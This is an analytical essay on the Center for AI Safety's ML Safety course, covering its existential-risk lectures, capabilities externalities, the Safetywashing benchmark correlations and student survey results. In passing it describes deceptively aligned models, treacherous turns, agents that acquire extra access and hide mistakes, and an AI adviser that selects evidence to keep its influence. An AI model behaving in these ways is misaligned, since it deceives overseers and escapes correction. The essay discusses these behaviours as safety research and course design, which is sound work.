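The conclusion doesn't follow, because theft adds a second user without removing the first. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that someone steals a model, and a thief would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster with it. If the developer has only a 1 per cent chance of causing one, the possibility of theft raises the total risk from 1 per cent to about 4 per cent. If the developer is as careless as the thief, it raises the risk from 10 per cent to 12.7 per cent. Preventing theft therefore reduces the risk by almost as much in the second case. The criticism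 is stronger if the two risks are not independent, for instance if a flaw in the model would cause the same disaster whoever was using it.

Cyber defence could also limit the damage from a model that is already misaligned. Hendrycks expects cyberattacks to be one of the fastest ways for a superintelligence to influence the world, since it could act through computers without a body. Better-protected power stations and banks would make such attacks harder.

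Another criticism on Hendrycks's list is that developers may need better security for particular models, but better security in general isn't useful. This is too strong if misaligned AI might attack ordinary infrastructure. But it does show a gap between Woodside's argument and the lecture. Intrusion detection and patching would help protect a valuable model, but none of the lecture's listed topics is specifically about preventing its theft.

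## Existential risk at the end of the course

The course ends with a block of five lectures on existential risk, a subject that has no section in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. In the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues emphasise long-term risks, describe how models might learn to deceive, mention power-seeking in one sentence, and warn that people might "cede too much control" to models. But they do not argue from the possibility of an existential catastrophe, as Woodside did when defending the course's lecture on cyber defence.

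### What the paper left out

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* deliberately omits a full discussion of existential risk. In *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, Hendrycks explains that he and his co-authors wrote the earlier paper for academics, many of whom "would not have been receptive" to one. He adds in a comment in the Alignment Newsletter that the paper avoids the term AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly anything a person can) so as not to alienate readers. For the same reason, it only hints at existential risks or uses the phrase "permanent catastrophe".

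Hendrycks thinks the paper's problems need thousands of researchers, and that more than a third of the ML research community should work on safety. Most academics and many industry researchers would reject a research programme that was only about AGI, so he wanted to attract them with interesting problems that also matter for present systems, and to make safety work prestigious. Researchers who had learned to deal with existing risks would then be easier to recruit to work on unfamiliar ones.

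For each problem in the paper, the comment adds a reason connected to existential risk. The table gives four examples.

| Problem | Reason in the paper | Reason in Hendrycks's comment |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Warns operators of hazards and new kinds of misuse | Could reveal engineered microorganisms or deceptive ML systems |
| Honesty | Gives people who monitor a model a more accurate impression of its beliefs | Avoids many treacherous turns |
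| Value clarification | Helps people revise goals as circumstances change | Makes humanity less likely to lock in bad values |
| Cybersecurity | Keeps attackers from taking over ML systems | Limits the spread of advanced models, which may be worse than the spread of nuclear weapons |

The two sets of reasons mostly support the same research, so a reader who accepts only the paper's reasons can still do useful work. But a researcher's purpose can affect the details of the work. Someone who wants a more reliable customer service chatbot might test an honesty method on ordinary factual errors, while someone worried about treacherous turns would test it on models with an incentive to hide information. If researchers know only the first purpose, many may solve the easier version of the problem.

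### Why the subject comes last

The Center for AI Safety designed the course with the same readers in mind, since it did not want to assume that ML researchers were already open to the idea of existential risk. It left the full argument until the end but introduced the subject earlier. The first slide lists the analysis of existential risks among the course's aims, the introductory lecture previews some of the hazards, and the lecture on Trojans returns to treacherous turns.

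This order lets sceptical students learn the methods and judge them on their merits. It also makes the closing lectures easier to follow, because students have already seen proxy gaming and hidden behaviour in real experiments. A commenter on *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* added that some students care only about the technical content. If the course stressed existential risk throughout, they might think they had to accept the arguments for it before working on the problems, or they might stop recommending the course.

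Because the course covers existential risk most fully at the end, students may not understand why they are learning the earlier material. Woodside answered several of the reviewer's doubts about relevance by mentioning treacherous turns or stolen models, but a student who drops out halfway may never hear such reasons. The reviewer also wanted more examples of possible failures near the beginning, although that would make it harder to meet the needs of the purely technical audience.

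Putting existential risk last also cannot strengthen the arguments about it. More sceptics may reach the last block, but they will still expect good reasons.

The later eight-week version relaxed the order slightly. In its second week, students could choose between a technical paper on systems that answer questions about a text and a reading that included an essay on why the easiest path to transformative AI probably leads to an AI takeover. This seems a sensible compromise, since it lets students read about the motivation early if they want to.

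### The arguments and the list of hazards

The block opens with the lecture X-Risk Overview, which gives several broad arguments about existential risk. According to the reviewer, these include instrumental convergence (power is useful for almost any goal) and goal misgeneralisation (the mouse looking for cheese was an example). The lecture also presents well-known people's opinions about the risk.

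Hendrycks and Mazeika, whose guide the block partly follows, do not claim that a catastrophe is likely. They note that people often consider the probability low, with some estimates in the single digits, in per cent, over the next century. Their argument is that even a small risk deserves attention if the loss would be permanent. They measure reliability in "nines":

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

Here p is the probability of success, so a system that succeeds 99 per cent of the time has two nines. If the yearly risk is constant, a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe over a century is about one in 2,000 per year, or about 3.3 nines. One more nine would reduce the risk over the century to about 0.5 per cent. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that no number of nines is good enough for a failure that can happen only once, though a company might decide that 3.3 is enough for an ordinary product.

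The next lecture, Possible Existential Hazards, covers six hazards listed in the *Schedule*. The last column of the table shows earlier lectures relevant to each one.

| Hazard | What could happen | Related lectures |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | People use AI to design or operate highly destructive weapons | Anomaly Detection, ML for Cyberdefense |
| Proxy gaming | A powerful system pursues a faulty measure of what people want and makes the world worse by their own standards | Adversarial Robustness, Detecting Emergent Behavior |
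| Treacherous turn | A model behaves well until people can no longer stop it, then acts against them | Trojans, Honest Models |
| Deceptive alignment | A model with the wrong goal plays along with its developers so that they won't correct it | Transparency, Honest Models |
| Value lock-in | AI makes the values of one powerful group, or of one period, permanent | Machine Ethics |
| Persuasive AI | Manipulative systems leave people unable to reason well about important decisions | ML for Improved Decision-Making |

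Treacherous turns and deceptive alignment overlap. A deceptively aligned model pretends to be aligned, and a treacherous turn occurs if it stops pretending. Weaponization differs from both because the model may do exactly what its user wants. Hendrycks and Mazeika mention that AI has already extended what is possible in aerial combat and chemical weapons.

The Center said it preferred to include too many hazards rather than too few, but the lecture's listed topics don't include enfeeblement, a hazard named in the guide by Hendrycks and Mazeika. Enfeeblement means that people hand over so many tasks to machines that they lose the knowledge they need to govern themselves. This can happen without any model deceiving anyone or seeking power, so it would have been a useful addition for students who doubt stories about scheming machines.

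### Whether the arguments are too thin

*My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* criticized the arguments as surface-level and called for concrete threat models, meaning step-by-step accounts of how today's systems could lead to a catastrophe. The reviewer found weaponized AI the most concrete example in the course, but had more trouble seeing how deceptive or persuasive AI would threaten humanity's existence, or how the methods taught earlier would prevent it. In a later comment, the reviewer suggested removing the chapter rather than quoting famous people without properly engaging with the arguments.

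Woodside replied that the section was incomplete and should be finished by the end of autumn. The commenter understood that Hendrycks planned to add more detailed arguments soon.

The reviewer conceded that very specific threat models can mislead. If students learn one story about a deceptive chatbot, they may look for a way to prevent that scenario and think they have solved the problem. Hendrycks and Mazeika also argue against demanding a direct path from each research project to a disaster it would prevent, because they think this assumes that accidents follow a simple chain of causes. A better safety culture, for example, may prevent many accidents without fitting obviously into any particular chain.

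This is a good defence of individual research projects, but the lecture still needed a fuller argument for the risk itself. An engineer who uses STAMP has to specify the losses to avoid and explain how the controls could fail. For persuasive AI, the lecture could have described a government that relies on AI advisers, an adviser that selects evidence to keep its own influence, and officials who gradually lose any independent way to check it. Students could then have discussed which of these steps was least plausible.

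Removing the chapter would have been a mistake, since several lectures depend on it for their motivation. Woodside later wrote that the summer programme should have included more counterarguments, such as those of the AI researcher Katja Grace. These would also help students with the final assignment, which asks them to evaluate the arguments for themselves.

### Natural selection among AI systems

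In August 2022 the Center announced a lecture on risks from human-AI coevolution that would also cover mesa-optimisation, in which training produces a model that itself pursues a goal, possibly not the one its developers intended. By early 2023 a lecture called Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans had replaced it. The *Schedule* lists the new lecture's topics as Lewontin's conditions, multiple AI agents, generalized Darwinism and mechanisms for cooperation, but not mesa-optimisation. Students in the eight-week version read the first three sections of a paper with the same title as the lecture.

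Generalized Darwinism is the view that evolution by natural selection can occur outside biology. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for this kind of evolution: individuals vary, they pass on their traits, and some traits lead to more copies than others. AI systems could meet all three. Companies build different agents, base new versions on old ones, and make more copies of those that perform well.

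Suppose 99 per cent of the sales agents in an industry are careful ones that ask for approval, and 1 per cent are pushy ones that acquire extra access and hide their mistakes. The pushy agents earn more, so each quarter companies make 10 per cent more copies of each of them than of each careful agent. After t quarters, the pushy agents' share is:

1.1^t / (99 + 1.1^t)

The figure is 6 per cent after five years, about half after 12 years and 95 per cent after 20. An industry full of pushy agents can arise without any company wanting it or any agent planning it, so the lecture partly meets the demand for threat models.

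However, the result depends on what makes companies copy an agent. If fines for hidden mistakes cut the number of copies of pushy agents by 15 per cent, each pushy agent leaves 1.1 × 0.85 = 0.935 times as many copies as a careful one, and the pushy agents' share shrinks. Developers, unlike animal breeders, can also change many copies at once by retraining their underlying model. Natural selection is therefore a much weaker threat where a few companies are subject to effective rules than where many companies or countries compete without any. The lecture would also need a further argument to get from pushy sales agents to a permanent loss of control or human extinction.

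### Capabilities externalities

The lecture Safety-Capabilities Balance is about what researchers should do. It focuses mainly on capabilities externalities, the gains in general AI ability that come as a side effect of safety research. The reviewer considered this emphasis crucial.

Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that a more intelligent model can avoid more accidents but can also do more damage if it has bad goals or a malicious user. Like a clever person, it may be neither honest nor kind. A researcher who improves a safety measure by making a model more intelligent may therefore leave the overall risk unchanged or make it arrive sooner. Many people already work on making AI more capable, so a safety researcher contributes more by improving safety beyond what ordinary progress would have achieved.

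For example, suppose that ordinary image classifiers gain one point of AUROC in anomaly detection for each point of accuracy. A researcher starts with a model with 80 per cent accuracy and 70 per cent AUROC, and tries two methods.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | AUROC of an ordinary model with that accuracy | Gain over the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Better detector | 80% | 78% | 70% | 8 points |
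| Larger network | 88% | 80% | 78% | 2 points |

The larger network has the best AUROC, but most of its improvement would have come anyway as models became more accurate. Hendrycks and Mazeika would prefer the better detector. They recommend that researchers always report a measure of general ability next to the safety measure, so readers can make this comparison.

The reviewer did not see why AUROC should count mainly as a safety measure and accuracy as a measure of capability. The example suggests that AUROC is useful as a safety measure only to the extent that it can improve without accuracy also improving, and that researchers have to check this for each method. In Hendrycks and Mazeika's data, more accurate models tend to be better at detecting anomalies, but a method can improve detection without making the model much more accurate.

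*Open Problems in AI X-Risk* applies the same test to its alignment problems. Hendrycks expects power aversion to make models less capable because it restricts their options. This avoids the externality, but it is also why armies might not want such a model. Honesty research is less clear-cut because a lie detector might reveal a model's hidden knowledge, which developers could use to improve its performance.

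Hendrycks and Mazeika consider three objections:

- Some long-term safety problems may require more capable models to study. They reply that there are enough neglected problems to work on now, and that safety researchers can use the models other people build.
- A well-intentioned company might want to advance capabilities so that it reaches powerful AI before a careless one. They doubt that any company could reliably keep a large lead, and think the money might reduce risk more if it went to safety research.
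- Safety work could create false confidence and lead companies to release models sooner. They reply that many companies still lacked credible safety efforts, but that the field should be on guard against this in future.

The reply about false confidence is the weakest, because it mostly postpones the problem. A safety method can speed up a model's use without changing its test scores. If a self-driving car becomes robust enough to sell, its maker has more money to develop the next one. Measuring accuracy as well as robustness would not reveal this effect.

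### Robustness and general ability

The reviewer in *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* doubted that the course followed its own advice, because making an image classifier robust to adversarial examples did not seem fundamentally different from making it a better classifier. Woodside replied that robustness and general capabilities are anticorrelated, since robust models tend to be less accurate, but he acknowledged that anomaly detection was somewhat more correlated with general ability.

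Two years later, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested claims of this kind on a large scale in *Safetywashing*. They gave dozens of language models ordinary ability tests, such as mathematics and reasoning, and combined the results into one capability score using a statistical method called principal component analysis. For the 26 chat models, this score captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the results. They then calculated the correlation between the models' capability ranking and their ranking on each safety test, which is 100 per cent when the two rankings are identical and −100 per cent when one is the reverse of the other. For image classifiers and calibration, they used accuracy instead of the capability score.

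Higher scores mean greater safety in every row of the table.

| Safety test | What a good score requires | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Recognising difficult natural photographs | 97.9% |
| PGD on ImageNet | Resisting small malicious changes to pictures | −41.8% |
| ANLI | Answering language questions chosen to fool older models | 81.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite prompts designed to bypass safeguards | −31.4% |
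| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Brier score, language | Accurate and well-calibrated answers | 95.5% |
| RMS calibration error, language | Well-calibrated answers | 20.1% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

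For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety tests they studied largely track general ability. They warn of "safetywashing", in which a developer presents a more capable model as a safer one.

On robustness, the reviewer and Woodside were both partly right. Woodside's claim holds for PGD, the attack that the course teaches in its lecture on adversarial robustness. But the correlation is moderate, and it comes from a comparison of 63 classifiers, all adversarially trained. The more accurate of these tended to be less robust, but that doesn't quite show that robust models are less accurate than ordinary ones. The reviewer's objection holds for ImageNet-A, where the more accurate classifier is almost always the more robust one, so it is stronger against research on unusual conditions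 than against research on deliberate attacks. The paper that introduced ImageNet-A is an optional reading on long tails in the eight-week version of the course.

The results support some of the course's other distinctions as well. TruthfulQA improves with general ability and resistance to sycophancy gets worse, which fits the advice to study honesty instead of truthfulness. The two calibration results support Hendrycks's warning about the Brier score. Ren and colleagues explain the difference by splitting the score into two parts:

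Brier score = squared calibration error + refinement

Refinement measures how uncertain the outcomes remain once the forecast is known. The overconfident weather forecaster described earlier has a Brier score of 0.25, with 0.04 from calibration error and 0.21 from refinement. Learning more about the weather can reduce the refinement term even if the forecaster remains just as overconfident.

The result for ETHICS is more awkward because the course uses this test as a main example of machine ethics. Its correlation of 82.2 per cent supports the reviewer's suspicion that it mostly measures pattern recognition. MACHIAVELLI, which tests models' behaviour rather than their knowledge, passes more easily.

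*Safetywashing* is not an independent check on the course, because Hendrycks contributed the idea for the study, suggested experiments and wrote the summaries of arguments for and against each research area. However, ETHICS, a test he helped to create, came out badly, which counts in the study's favour. The study covers little of the course's monitoring block, since it leaves out anomaly detection, transparency and Trojans, which lacked well-established benchmarks.

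A correlation across models also can't show whether a particular method has side effects. In the invented example above, AUROC rises with accuracy across ordinary models, but the better detector improves AUROC alone. A method could also improve both resistance to jailbreaks and general ability, even though the two usually diverge. Ren and colleagues add that a low correlation doesn't make a test good, and that correlations can change as training methods do. They think ANLI, for instance, may once have measured something distinct from general ability.

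Perhaps their most useful finding for a student is that verbal arguments predicted the results poorly. There were similar reasons to expect both ANLI and jailbreaks to be separate from general ability, but only jailbreaks were. This supports the course's advice to measure externalities but counts against relying on the reasoned estimates in *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*.

### What happened with students

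The best record of the course in use comes from ML Safety Scholars, the 2022 summer programme. Its manager, Woodside, published a detailed report. More than 450 people applied and the Center admitted just over 100, mostly undergraduates. Of these, 63 graduated and 41 dropped out. The most common reasons for leaving were personal, family or health problems (13 students) and wanting to spend the time on other things (12). Eight of the 41 had plagiarised.

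The programme lasted ten weeks and paid a stipend of $4,500, or $500 less for students who skipped the final project. Most graduates said they could not have taken part without the stipend. The ML safety course was allotted three weeks, but the deep learning material before it was so demanding that Woodside estimates students spent only about two weeks' worth of time on safety.

All 63 graduates completed an anonymous survey, which they had to do to receive their final stipend. They rated the safety course highly, and 44 said the programme had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, while only one said it had made them think it was less important. Some students became less interested in doing safety research, but Woodside didn't consider this a failure, since many had joined to find out whether the work suited them.

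The survey shows that most students who finished the course were satisfied, but it excludes everyone who dropped out, so it cannot show how the whole group felt. Of the graduates, 70 per cent said that AI safety now seemed more important. Among all students, the share could be anywhere from 42 per cent, if none of the 41 dropouts would have said so, to 82 per cent, if all of them would have. The survey also underrepresents women, who were much more likely to drop out.

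The Center had designed the course for sceptical ML researchers, but 90 per cent of the graduates had already had some contact with effective altruism or AI safety, and two-thirds had read a book on AI safety. The readings suited this group. They included a long report by Joseph Carlsmith on power-seeking AI, and *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling* lists a talk by Carlsmith on the same subject among the materials that effective altruists like.

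The trial also did not test the decision to put existential risk last, because students had already spent weeks on the subject before they reached the closing lectures. According to *Preparing for ML Safety Scholars*, they watched a documentary about the dangers of AI in the first week, read essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this may be the most important century in the fourth, and read Carlsmith's report in the fifth. They started the safety course in the sixth. For one discussion question, they had to analyse the claim that deep learning can't be deceptive because it is "just a mechanism" made of mathematical operations. Any change in their opinions could have come from these readings, the talks by visiting speakers or the course itself.

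Students' accounts of what changed their minds are also less reliable than answers collected before and after the course. The exams and written work are better evidence of learning, and Woodside says they suggest that students had "some grasp" of the safety material. He regarded the students' later careers as the real test and planned a follow-up survey for the spring.

The course ran again in 2023 in a form closer to its original purpose. The spring version required at least five hours a week for eight weeks and some knowledge of deep learning, and it paid students $500 on completion. A student could finish it in about 40 hours, roughly one week's work in the summer programme. The notice describes only plans, so it doesn't show whether the course worked better for people who already knew ML. The Center could test whether the order of topics matters by giving two groups of ML researchers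 the same lectures, with the block on existential risk first for one group and last for the other, then comparing how many finish and what they go on to study.
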